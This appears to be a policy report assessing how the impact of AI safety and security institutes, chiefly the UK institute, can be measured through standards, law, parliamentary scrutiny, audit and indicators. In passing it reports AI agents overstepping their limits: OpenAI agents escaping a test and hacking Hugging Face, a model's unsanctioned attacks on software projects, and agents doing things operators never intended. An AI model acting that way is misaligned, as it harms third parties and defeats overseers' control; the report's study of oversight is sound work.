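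Institutes can also borrow from codes of practice. The network's 2026 guidance on testing discusses whether results hold outside the test, and it cites an appendix to the EU code that requires this of model evaluations. Anyone who compared the two documents without checking their dates could easily credit the institutes with an idea they took from the code.

California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It drew on recommendations from an expert group that the governor convened after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment think tank, was one of the group's leaders and had welcomed the Seoul commitments in the British announcement. The British government could therefore have influenced the law indirectly, but neither this connection nor the San Francisco office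 that the institute announced in May 2024 is evidence that the institute itself did.

SB 53 could give an institute's work legal weight. A developer must explain, in a document for which it is legally answerable, how its framework takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice, though it need not follow NIST guidelines. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the US and abroad. An institute could influence those choices even if it had no part in drafting the statute.

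New York's governor presented the RAISE Act as building on California's framework, SB 53. If an institute indirectly influenced SB 53, the New York law would reflect that same influence and should not count as a separate success.

### Technical standards and the scientific report

The US centre's influence on NIST's guidance is documented because the centre is part of NIST and led the work. Under its earlier name, it drafted AI 800-1, on the misuse of powerful models, and in 2026 it released a draft of AI 800-2, on automated tests of language models. NIST has since added AI 800-3, which urges evaluators to use an explicit statistical model when they analyse results.

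These documents are outputs, and following them is voluntary, but they could have consequences through government purchasing. The US centre has an agreement to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI, and a large customer can insist on a test that no law requires. If an agency refused a product or made a supplier change it because of such a test, that would be evidence of an outcome.

There is less evidence of influence at ISO and the IEC, the international bodies through which national committees agree on technical standards. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how organisations should manage the AI systems they build or use. It came out in December 2023, a month after the first institutes opened and after years of drafting, so the institutes can hardly have shaped it. They could still influence later standards, but the British government has offered no example. In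 March 2026, Baroness Lloyd of Effra was asked in parliament how ministers were helping the UK institute to support international standard-setting. She cited its agreements with American and Singaporean counterparts and its role in the network, but did not name a standard.

The International AI Safety Report, commissioned by the 30 nations at the Bletchley summit, reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce those risks. The institute coordinated the interim version, which appeared four days before the Seoul commitments, and 96 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025. The institute undoubtedly played a role, but it organised other people's expertise, and most of the findings came from research done elsewhere. Another secretariat could have done this, though perhaps not within six months of the summit. The report also avoids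 recommending particular policies, which makes it easier for governments to accept but means that its influence on any clause in a law is harder to trace.

### What the network has agreed on

Nine countries and the EU belong to the international network of institutes, which began in November 2024. The network used to have "AI Safety Institutes" in its name, but the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that it would now be called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator.

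In February 2026, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science published eight points of agreement. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed, among other things, that evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check for errors, and state how uncertain the results are. Few scientists would object to these points, but NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* shows that the US also endorsed them, at a time when Washington and Brussels disagreed about almost everything else in AI policy.

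The members did not settle how much evaluators should publish about dangerous abilities, or whether every test needs an explanation of how the measured ability could cause harm. They agreed on the need to test finished products as well as bare models, but not on how to do it. Critics of the UK institute had demanded product testing since 2024.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science then published *Best Practice* (2026), a detailed guide to automated testing. It advises evaluators to check whether a published set of questions has become so easy that it no longer separates the best models, and whether a model may have seen the questions in training. It also advises them to compare a sample of the automated grades with human judgements.

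One piece of advice for comparing models is that the grading should always be the same, but the instructions may differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do. A prompt that suits one company's model may handicap another's, so a test that used it for both would partly measure the prompt.

The guidance leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. It also leaves most problems specific to testing AI agents to other documents, and does not cover how to interpret results. The UK institute's best-known findings, on jailbreaks and simulated network attacks, come from these excluded kinds of testing. The network plans to cover agents next.

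The guidance is the clearest evidence of one institute's work influencing a text agreed by others, because it names NIST AI 800-2 as the main document it builds on. It also uses "capability elicitation", the UK institute's preferred term, for what NIST calls "performance optimisation". This is weak evidence of British influence, since METR and other testers also use the term.

It is much less clear whether anyone outside the network uses the guidance. It is intended for independent evaluators who test models for businesses and governments. The Australian government published it for evaluators in Australia in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), and the AI Security Institute explained its purpose in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), but neither publication names an evaluator who has adopted it. Four months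 is a short time for evaluators to do so. Signs of use would be contracts that require the guidance or citations of it in evaluators' reports.

The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a joint exercise in which members, led by the UK, Singapore and Japan, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber risks. If such exercises produce common methods, they could keep governments from each developing their own standards, which CEPA warns would leave companies facing a patchwork of overlapping tests.

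### A standard that spreads as software

The UK institute may have influenced testing practice more through Inspect, a free tool it released in spring 2024, than through any document. Researchers can use Inspect to set up a test in several steps, run it on different companies' models, score the answers and keep a detailed log. A companion collection holds more than 200 ready-made tests.

The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research dropped its own testing software after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". Apollo now builds all its new tests on Inspect. A member of METR's technical staff calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. The institute chose which users to quote, but Apollo's switch is better evidence than praise, because replacing working software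 takes time and money. Inspect has more than 240 contributors from inside and outside the institute, and according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes use it.

This influence counts as documented under the four questions. The institute made the tool, the users credit it, and at least one of them abandoned an alternative. Judging by Apollo's remark, it would otherwise have spent some months building similar features. The tool saved that time for Apollo and for other organisations that would have done the same work separately.

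Shared software makes results easier to compare, because two teams can run the same test and read each other's logs, but the teams can still reach different judgements. They will report different abilities if they set different token limits, and Inspect does not define how dangerous a model must be before its developer should hold it back. A bug in a shared tool could also distort many organisations' results in the same direction.

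Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the established standard for public bodies, companies and non-profits if the government keeps supporting it. They add that this would lower costs for new testing firms and give British ones an advantage, since they could hire people who already know the software. None of this would require legislation, but a developer could adopt Inspect and still ignore any worrying results.

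### The statement of October 2026

In September 2026 the prime minister promised the UN General Assembly that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. On 12 October the UK institute (AISI) set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need. It argued that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their systems.

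The institute says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and instead offers its expertise to an industry-wide effort. It hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. It had no legal powers to impose requirements itself, but it could have recommended that the government make the practices compulsory.

Others want to write the standards too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported in September that the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory organisation, modelled on the one that oversees American brokers and investment firms. Two weeks later, six companies signed a four-point plan with the White House that emphasised independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety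 commitments*. Both came before the institute's statement, so if British best practice ends up resembling either, the institute may have followed the industry rather than led it.

The companies' body would have an advantage because its founders control the systems the standards would cover. It would also have a conflict of interest, since strict standards would cost those founders money. The institute could be useful by making proposals that the companies would not make themselves. If a practice first appeared in the October statement, before any developer had adopted it, and later appeared in an industry standard, that would be good evidence of influence.

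### The British law that has not come

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won, but its government has not introduced a bill to do this. In 2026, Ritchie, a supporter of the party, was still urging it to keep the promise.

Ministers have put forward two related measures, but neither contains the duties on frontier developers that the manifesto described. The cyber security bill, which they cited to businesses in April 2026, concerns the protection of networks and essential services. A narrower proposal from November 2025 would let approved organisations test whether models can generate images of child sexual abuse, testing that the criminal law had made risky. It would not require developers to have their models tested.

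Statements made at Seoul give some support to the view that voluntary work is preparation for law. Bengio welcomed the commitments but thought other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. This has partly happened abroad, where the EU code and SB 53 both call for frameworks of the kind companies promised at Seoul. Ritchie wants Britain to do the same by enforcing the Seoul principles, including testing before release. A British regulator could then draw on three years of the institute's methods and experience.

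The history of those laws, however, suggests that the institutes did little to bring them about. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, more than two years before the first institute opened. California passed its law without having an institute, while Britain has the largest institute but no law for frontier developers. These cases are too few to prove much, and the cause could run in the opposite direction, since a government that is reluctant to legislate has good reason to prefer a body that relies on voluntary cooperation.

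The charge that the institute has become a substitute for law needs evidence that it changed what ministers did. The closest evidence comes from the previous government. For *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Computer Weekly asked the department when it would push for mandatory rules and whether voluntary promises were enough, given the institute's trouble getting early access to models. The department answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". It deflected a question about law by pointing to the voluntary commitments, not to the institute.

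The present government has given a different reason for the delay. Ritchie quotes Baroness Lloyd as defending a "context-based approach", in which existing regulators deal with AI in the sectors they understand. On that account, the medicines, communications and financial regulators, rather than the institute, take the place of a law on frontier models. The government may also have delayed because it wants to attract AI companies or avoid a quarrel with Washington. Any of these reasons would have applied even if the institute had never existed.

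The two views also lead to different predictions about the October statement. If voluntary work is a step towards legislation, a bill should eventually refer to the institute's best practice, much as SB 53 refers to standards and the AI Act relies on its code. If it is a substitute for legislation, ministers will cite the same best practice as a reason why no bill is needed.

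## What parliaments, auditors and the public can check

In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, a minister said that the UK institute's testing "is making models safer" and that companies were using its findings to strengthen their safeguards. To check this, an outsider would need to know which flaws the testers reported and when, what each developer changed, and whether the attacks still worked afterwards. Very little of that is public. People who repeat the claim mostly get it from the government or the developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, for example, cite the annual report of the department that then ran the institute. A claim that appears in a ministerial speech, an official report and an independent article can therefore rest on a single source.

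### What the UK institute publishes

| Record | What the public can see | What usually stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Reports on selected models, and trends across models that the institute does not always name | Full reports, and a list of all the tests it has run |
| Access agreements | Announcements and broad, non-binding agreements with some companies | The terms for a particular model, such as how many days the testers get |
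| Recommendations to developers | A few examples, mostly from the developers | The rest |
| Developers' responses | What OpenAI and Anthropic chose to describe in 2025 | Most dates and retests, and any refusals to act |
| Advice to ministers | The November letter to the prime minister, and findings that ministers quote | Briefings to departments and security agencies |

The institute has tested more than 30 models, but outsiders have no full list of the tests, so they cannot tell whether the published results are typical. Medicine had a similar problem when drug companies published favourable trials and withheld others. Researchers now enter trials in public registers before they start, so others can see when a result is missing. The institute already writes down its methods and scoring rules before a test. It could also list the model's name, the date and the subjects tested in a public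 register once the model is on sale, without revealing anything dangerous.

The institute's reports on individual models have become narrower but in some ways more detailed since the joint British and American reports of late 2024. Each joint report covered several subjects, including biology, cyber-attacks and software development. The best-known reports of 2026 each cover one, such as Mythos's ability to attack networks or GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks on software projects. They give the number of runs, often the cost, and even the testers' own mistakes, such as the configuration error in Zero Energy, but they show less about how a model's risks in one area compare with its risks in another. Without a list of tests, outsiders can't tell whether the institute now publishes a larger or smaller share of what it learns.

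In the US the direction is clearer, because the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June 2026.

British citizens can also ask for documents under the Freedom of Information Act, since the institute is part of a government department. But much of what an outsider would most want to see falls under the Act's exemptions for national security and commercial interests, or its stronger exemption for information that a company supplied in confidence.

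### A meeting that took three months to arrange

Parliamentary committees have pressed for more openness since 2024. That year a House of Lords committee wanted "enhanced governance and transparency measures" at the institute to guard against regulatory capture, according to the UK government's response. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access before release, Mark Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*. The new government agreed in its reply that AI needed its own legislation and promised a consultation "shortly", according to SCL's summary, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). A month later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), told the same committee that he would keep both Houses informed of the institute's work.

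In July 2026 another committee of MPs, the Business and Trade Committee, was finishing an inquiry into AI and jobs. It questioned three ministers on 8 July (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026) and asked that month to meet the institute. On 7 September its chair, Liam Byrne, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). The institute had not confirmed the request until that week, and had then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" and asked for a reply by 15 September.

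Any reply from de Zoete is hard to find in public, though he may well have sent one. Narayan, the AI minister, wrote to Byrne on 23 September about a different matter. Answering a question about regulation, Narayan (2026) confirmed that he had not written to cabinet colleagues on the subject the week before, and enclosed a copy of his article in the Times.

The institute had some excuse for the delay, because it was moving between departments that summer and dealing with the accident that led it to pause its riskiest tests. Those were also good reasons for MPs to want to see it. Another official body responded more quickly. The Treasury Committee wrote to the National Cyber Security Centre about frontier models on 25 June (*Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026), and the centre replied three weeks later, on 16 July (National Cyber Security Centre, 2026).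 A letter is easier to produce than a meeting, but the centre belongs to an intelligence agency and presumably has more information to keep secret.

Byrne's committee eventually got its meeting, which was held in public. On 22 September it invited the institute and four developers to a hearing, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). The committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists the witnesses for the 13 October session. Critics and researchers spoke first, including Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, followed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. De Zoete appeared last, alongside the top civil servant at the Cabinet Office and a senior official from the business department.

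This order was useful because it let the MPs ask the companies how they worked with the institute before hearing the institute's own account. The MPs also had background from outside the government, in a House of Commons Library briefing published the day before, *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), on the risks and how governments manage them. But de Zoete shared the final panel with two officials who had to answer for government policy, and the headline from the session was about policy. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), Byrne's summary was that officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act".

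### Whether voluntary commitments suffice

Three days before Byrne complained, the chair of the science committee, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. She asked what the government made of the incident, whether developers had to report such events, how confident ministers were in developers' own testing, and whether voluntary commitments "remain sufficient". She also raised a conflict of interest involving Matt Clifford, who had taken a post at Anthropic while chairing the public research agency ARIA. Onwurah set a deadline of 18 September for a reply and said she would publish it. A reply is hard to find, though one may exist.

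An MP had asked nearly the same question in May. In the exchange that Westminster Brief reproduces, the minister pointed to existing rules on how people use AI and to new powers over chatbots, neither of which requires a developer to let the institute test a model. In October officials still had no decision to report. Byrne's committee in effect answered no in its November report, partly because voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that developers disclose incidents. Less than two weeks later, according to the transcript that Byrne published, Burnham told MPs that developers should have to be open about what they know and "report incidents rapidly". His proposal suggests that the prime minister is not satisfied with the present arrangements. The government normally has two months to respond to a committee's report, so a formal answer is due around the middle of January 2027.

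### Which committee is responsible

The reorganisation of July 2026 left it unclear which parliamentary committee should scrutinise the institute. The science committee's job, according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee*, was to examine the department that Burnham abolished, along with the use of scientific evidence across government. Onwurah was still writing as its chair in September, but the committee's future is unclear. By late September the Business and Trade Committee had taken the name Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It formally examines the spending, administration and policy of the department with the same name, but the institute belongs to the Cabinet Office, which the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee has traditionally covered.

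In practice Byrne's committee has taken on the job. It has grounds to do so because Narayan is a minister in both departments, and nobody stopped it from questioning de Zoete. It has also opened an inquiry with no end date and promised to track what the government does about its recommendations. Other committees are working on related subjects. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticised the lack of a single body to coordinate AI regulation, and parliament's own oversight arguably has the same problem. The danger is that the institute answers several committees' questions about the latest alarming model while none of them follows its budget and results from year to year.

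### What ministers disclose in their answers

Any MP can put a written question to a minister, and parliament publishes the reply. The replies about the institute contain useful information on some subjects and very little on others.

In July 2025 an MP asked how the government would make companies keep the promises they had made in Seoul. Feryal Clark, then a junior minister, replied that the government expected them to do so and that the institute was talking to all the major developers. Clark didn't say whether any company had failed to keep its promises. Anyone could have partly checked this from public sources, since six of the original 16 signatories were still missing from a list of published safety policies five months later.

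On 5 March 2026, Narayan answered an MP's question about the adequacy of current modelling of frontier AI risks by explaining what the institute is for, without assessing the modelling. Later that month another MP asked by what mechanisms the institute received "systematic information" about AI incidents in critical infrastructure. Narayan replied that close collaboration with industry enabled information-sharing, but named no mechanism. Few may have existed, since Byrne's committee later listed the absence of mandatory incident reporting among its ten gaps.

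Ministers disclose more about money and access. The government said its fund for research on keeping AI under control was worth £15 million in January 2026 and up to £27 million in March. In June a minister told the Lords that the institute was one of very few organisations that could use Mythos and Fable before their launch, and that this early access had helped to identify risks. The minister did not say what the risks were or what Anthropic did about them.

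Ministers also disclose bad news about AI, including some that embarrasses the institute. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to the Commons on 7 September, Narayan (2026) listed the institute with OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations whose agents had done things their operators never intended. He added that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Ministers had given the doubling time as four months in their April letter to businesses. Outsiders can spot this discrepancy because the institute published its own estimate, but they have no similar figure for checking a minister's claim about repairs.

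Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025) is a published note that officials wrote to prepare their minister for questions about the institute, including suggested answers. Readers can compare the officials' advice with what the minister said, though a script for a minister is poor evidence that an institute works. Britain could publish similar notes at little cost.

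### Audit

The National Audit Office (NAO) examines public spending on parliament's behalf and has a legal right to see departments' papers. It carries out financial audits to check that a department's accounts are accurate and that the money went where parliament intended. It also carries out separate value-for-money studies to assess what the money achieved and whether the department could have achieved it for less.

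There is no sign that the National Audit Office (NAO) has done a value-for-money study of the institute. In late November 2026, the NAO's *Science and innovation* page listed recent studies of research infrastructure, research grants and innovation in transport, but no finished or ongoing study of the institute. The page covers only one subject heading, so a study could be filed elsewhere. The NAO's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025) includes an organisation chart that places the institute under a director general who was also responsible for "AI opportunities". The same official therefore answered for both promoting AI and looking into its dangers, and an auditor might reasonably ask how that worked.

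The omission is understandable. The institute's £66 million a year is less than 0.5% of the £14.2 billion that the department and its agencies spent in 2024-25, and an auditor who prioritises by spending will look at research grants first. The NAO has also warned that some of the government's accountability rules are poorly suited to small bodies. A full study would take time from testers who already have too little. Even so, the NAO could compare the institute's findings with the developers' replies and check the dates of each, which no outsider can do. It could also ask whether private testers would have done some of the work for less. It would not judge whether Britain should have such an institute, because it does not question the merits of government policy.

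The Government Accountability Office does similar work for the US Congress and could examine the American centre. In 2023 several members of Congress wrote directly to NIST about how it was awarding research grants, and in 2026 Senator Ted Budd called for the centre to resume publishing.

### Reasons for secrecy, and how much they cover

A full test report could help an attacker. It might contain the exact wording that defeats a filter, or correct instructions the model gave for making a toxin. Editors can remove these details and leave the date, the severity and whether the developer fixed the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly this in 2025 when they described flaws in general terms. If the developer has repaired the flaw, an institute can also publish the details after a delay, as computer security researchers often do after about 90 days. Delay does not make it safe to publish instructions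 for a toxin, or a trick that still works against other companies' models. The risk of helping attackers does not justify withholding the number of flaws that developers repaired before release.

Companies' confidential information is harder to deal with. Testers see unreleased products, the design of safeguards and lists of known weaknesses. A redacted report can leave out the design, and a company's launch plans stop being sensitive on launch day. The remaining findings may be embarrassing rather than trade secrets, but while access is voluntary, a company that dislikes a report can withhold its next model. An institute that published everything might soon have few models to test. This seems the best argument for secrecy, and a legal right of access would weaken it, at least for developers that British law can reach. Without such a right, the institute and a developer could still settle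 the terms of publication before testing begins, when neither knows how the model will do, and make those terms public.

Redaction and delay are least useful when the reason for secrecy is national security. Testers may draw on intelligence about what a hostile group is attempting, and a result may reveal which British systems an attacker could break into. Even a blacked-out paragraph can show an enemy where to look, and the information may stay sensitive for decades. A closed briefing works better. Most MPs on ordinary committees have no security clearance, but parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee already hears classified evidence about the intelligence agencies. The government would have to decide whether the committee's remit covers the institute.

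The prime minister can also choose to publish advice. De Zoete and Burnikell dated their letter to Burnham 29 November, and his office put all four pages online the next afternoon. Publishing a letter on such a highly sensitive subject shows that secrecy is partly a choice. But Burnham had a policy to announce, and the letter supported it. A government is less likely to publish advice that makes its policy look bad.

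In the US, the Federation of American Scientists argues that people should not have to accept important claims about AI on "institutional faith". Closed scrutiny can reduce how much faith they need, even though the public never sees the evidence. For example, Narayan has stated that developers had addressed the institute's findings before release. To check this, a committee with a cleared technical adviser, or the NAO, could pick 15 findings at random from the institute's records and ask for proof of each repair. The inspectors would have to choose the cases themselves, from a complete list. If developers had left a fifth of the flaws open, the chance of finding at least one of them would be about 96%. If they had left only one in twenty open, the chance would be 54%, so a clean sample would not prove that every repair happened. The inspectors would publish the result without describing any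 of the flaws.

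## Indicators proposed for measuring impact

An indicator is an observable quantity that people use as a sign of impact. Even with complete records from an institute, an evaluator has to choose which indicators to use. Most of the indicators in regular use measure how large or busy an institute is, because those numbers are easy to collect.

### What people count now

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reported the UK institute's model tests, technical staff and access agreements. It also set aside £240 million for the institute over the four years from April 2026. The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, was already using staff numbers as a sign of progress in February 2024, when it reported 23 technical researchers and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

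In a review of 2025, Beaumont counts models and vulnerabilities, names the kinds of organisation that use the institute's software, and mentions thousands of proposals for its research programmes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add imitation as an indicator, pointing out that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, partly in recognition of the UK institute's success. In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, came closer to describing an outcome by mentioning work with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used".

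MPs have taken more interest in access. Rowe reported that the Commons science committee asked in 2024 for the names of developers that had refused access. Access could easily be measured as the share of major releases that the institute tested beforehand.

*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for NIST, mentions three indicators for technical standards: whether a regulation refers to the standard, how many laboratories are accredited to run its test, and how many products are certified. Lane observes that people often treat a finished standard as a goal in itself. For example, NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the US centre's draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task. Publishing the guide would count as an output, but Lane's indicators would not change until someone used it.

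The UK institute's purpose suggests two more indicators. Narayan told parliament in April 2026 that the institute's role is to build evidence that informs government decisions, so one indicator could be the number of decisions that cite this evidence. Its mission is also to minimise surprise, as repeated in a £5 million contract notice on the procurement site Find a Tender, so another could be the accuracy of its predictions.

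Four other indicators would fill gaps in the public record, though nobody is known to have proposed them. They are the number of days of access testers get, the share of their recommendations that developers adopt, the time developers take to fix a flaw, and the number of flaws that only the testers found.

### Four tests of an indicator

Four questions help to sort the useful indicators from the rest:

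- Does the indicator track reduced risk?
- Can anyone credit a change in it to the institute?
- Could someone improve the number without improving the work?
- Can outsiders see it?

The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its central guidance on evaluating public programmes, asks departments to set out a theory of change, the chain of steps by which spending should lead to a result, with the assumptions behind each step. It also suggests writing down why each step might fail. For a testing institute, the chain starts with its budget and ends with a failed attack. An indicator from late in the chain is better evidence of reduced risk than an early one, because fewer steps remain that could go wrong.

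An indicator can measure a final outcome but not a relevant one. For example, the survey of online harm that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology uses has little to do with the dangers that the institute studies. The share of adults who reported potentially harmful content or behaviour was 63% in spring 2022 and 66% in summer 2025, and the department says that part of the increase since 2021 came from adding new kinds of content to the survey.

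Institutes also have aims other than reducing risk. The AI Security Institute wants to influence how companies develop AI and policy around the world. In March 2026 NIST listed five priorities for the US centre, including spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking competition with China. Under these priorities, higher foreign sales of American models would count as success even if the models were no safer.

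How much credit an institute deserves depends on what would have happened without it, and comparing a number before and after a policy began is a poor way to estimate that. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* warns that such comparisons typically give the lowest level of confidence, unless the policy is the only plausible explanation for the change. The 40-fold increase in the time an expert needed to jailbreak a model comes from this kind of comparison, and it has several plausible explanations other than an institute's work.

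A comparison group helps show how much of an improvement to credit to an institute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers who work with an institute repair 40% of serious flaws within a week in one year and 70% in the next, while developers it never tested go from 40% to 60%. The first group gained 30 percentage points and the second gained 20, which leaves only 10 points to credit to the institute. Lane often prefers this comparison of changes to a simple comparison of results, but warns that companies that volunteer may differ from those that don't. Developers that invite testers in may already have been improving faster than the rest, in which case even 10 points would overstate the institute's effect.

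A controlled experiment would deal with that problem. According to the UK government's guidance, experiments are less feasible when there are few cases, when the programme keeps changing and when it starts everywhere at once, all of which apply to the UK institute. In such cases the guidance recommends collecting evidence on each link in the causal chain and ruling out other explanations. An annex to the UK government's *Magenta Book* describes one such method, realist evaluation, which tests theories about how a programme works and why its results differ between settings. It needs no comparison group, but it takes a lot of time.

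Occasionally the causal link can be observed directly. The main guidance gives the example of a project that brings water to a village, after which households spend less time fetching it. The cause is clear without studying a second village for comparison. OpenAI's one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent is a similar but less clear case. The US centre's report almost certainly caused OpenAI to make the repair that day, but nobody knows how long the flaws would otherwise have lasted.

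An institute could run a small experiment to estimate how often a developer would have found the same flaws without its help. Suppose it finds 40 minor flaws in a model well before launch and waits a week to report 20 of them, chosen at random. If the developer's own staff find 5 of those 20 in that time, they would probably have found about a quarter of all 40 within a week without help. The delay would put no customers at risk as long as the developer still had time to fix all the flaws before release. The result might not apply to serious flaws, which an institute should report at once.

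The government's guidance says evaluations should be "as open as possible and as closed as necessary". Several of the most useful indicators fail the fourth test only because nobody publishes them.

### How the indicators compare

The grades below are rough judgements. "Partly" covers a wide range.

| Indicator | In use or proposed? | Tracks reduced risk? | Creditable to the institute? | Hard to game? | Visible to outsiders? |
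|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | In use | Weakly | Yes | No, a brief test counts too | The total, but no full list |
| Staff and budget | In use | Weakly | No, ministers set the budget | Mostly | Yes |
| Vulnerabilities found | In use | Weakly | Partly, others may have found them | No, trivial flaws count too | Rough totals |
| Tool adoption | In use | Indirectly | Mostly | Partly, downloading a tool costs nothing | Yes |
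| Imitation abroad | In use | Weakly | Doubtful | No, renaming an office counts too | Yes |
| Share of major releases tested beforehand | Close to a 2024 proposal | Partly | Partly, developers grant access | Partly | Only some cases |
| Days of access | No known proposer | Partly | Partly, developers grant access | No, access to a restricted version counts too | Rarely |
| Share of recommendations adopted | No known proposer | Partly | Partly | No, easy requests raise it | No |
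| Time to repair | No known proposer | Mostly, if repairs hold | Partly | Partly, a narrow repair is quicker | Rarely |
| Flaws found by no one else | No known proposer | Mostly, if they are serious | Yes | Partly | No |
| Decisions that cite the institute | Implied by its role | Partly | Partly | No, a citation costs nothing | Public decisions only |
| Accuracy of predictions | Implied by its mission | Indirectly | Yes | Mostly, if outsiders choose the questions | Yes, if published in advance |

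### Why the easiest numbers reveal least about risk

The easiest numbers to collect are counts of an institute's own work, which is the first step towards impact. Later steps happen inside other organisations, which often keep them confidential.

In an invented example, the institute that reports fewer flaws leads to more useful repairs, meaning proper repairs of serious flaws that the developer had missed. One institute reports 100 flaws. Ten are serious, the developer had missed two of those, and it properly repairs one of the two. Another institute reports only 20 flaws. Ten are serious, the developer had missed five of those, and it properly repairs four of the five.

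A count of tests also doesn't show what share of models an institute has tested. If an institute tests 10 of 20 major models in one year and 15 of 50 in the next, its count rises by half while its coverage falls from 50% to 30%. The tests may also measure the wrong things. Many evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that evaluation practices in 2024 suited companies better than the public or regulators, because large companies prioritized performance and risks to their own reputation. An institute that copied their methods could test more models every year and still neglect the harms that matter most to the public.

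Institutes' budgets are often hard to compare. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists £100 million until 2030 for the UK, $10 million for 2024/2025 for the US and €46.5 million in set-up funding for the EU AI Office. These sums cover different periods and pay for different jobs. Even a perfect comparison would show only how much governments were willing to spend. A sudden loss of staff or money is more informative, because an institute that cannot pay its testers will soon do less work overall.

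Imitation abroad is also weak evidence of impact. By October 2024, less than a year after the UK institute opened, Araujo and colleagues counted six other jurisdictions with similar bodies. The UK institute had published few results by then, so most of these governments were probably copying the idea because it appealed to them, without evidence that it worked. The EU had been designing an institution to govern AI since 2021, before the UK institute opened, and Singapore gave the role to a body it already had.

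Sources differ on which institute they credit for bringing these bodies together. NIST states that the US centre founded the international network. Beaumont writes that the UK institute helped to launch it, and Greenberg, reporting for a technology news site, describes the UK institute as its leader. These accounts are compatible, but an evaluator who gave each institute full credit would count the same network twice.

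Tool adoption is the best indicator in regular use, provided it counts not downloads but organisations that replaced their own software with the tool, as Apollo Research did with Inspect. The same distinction applies to the US centre's work on federal purchasing. NIST has announced that the centre will help develop evaluations for a shared AI platform run by the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The number of agencies on the platform would indicate how far the centre's methods had spread, but not whether they had changed what the agencies bought.

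### What the harder numbers would add

The share of major releases tested before launch corrects the main fault of a simple count, but someone has to decide which releases are major. If the institute decides after launch, it can leave out the ones it missed. The share also counts a one-day test the same as a one-month test, so it should be reported with the number of days testers had access. Those days should count only if testers had the version they needed, with its safeguards switched off where necessary. Both numbers depend heavily on developers and foreign governments, as the interruption in autumn 2026 showed, so a fall in either should be read first as a sign of problems with the access arrangement and only then as a criticism of the staff.

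The average time to repair can hide the worst cases. If a developer repairs nine of ten serious flaws in two days each and never repairs the tenth, the average for completed repairs is still two days. The share of serious flaws still open after 30 days would include the unrepaired one. A repair should count only once it has survived a new round of attacks.

The number of flaws that only the institute found comes closest to measuring its own contribution, and comparing its list with the developer's is a starting point for counting them. But the number also depends on how thoroughly the developer tests. It will rise if the developer lays off half its testers, and it will fall if the institute teaches the developer to find such flaws itself, although the public is then better off. A fall is therefore a good sign only if the developer's own testing has improved.

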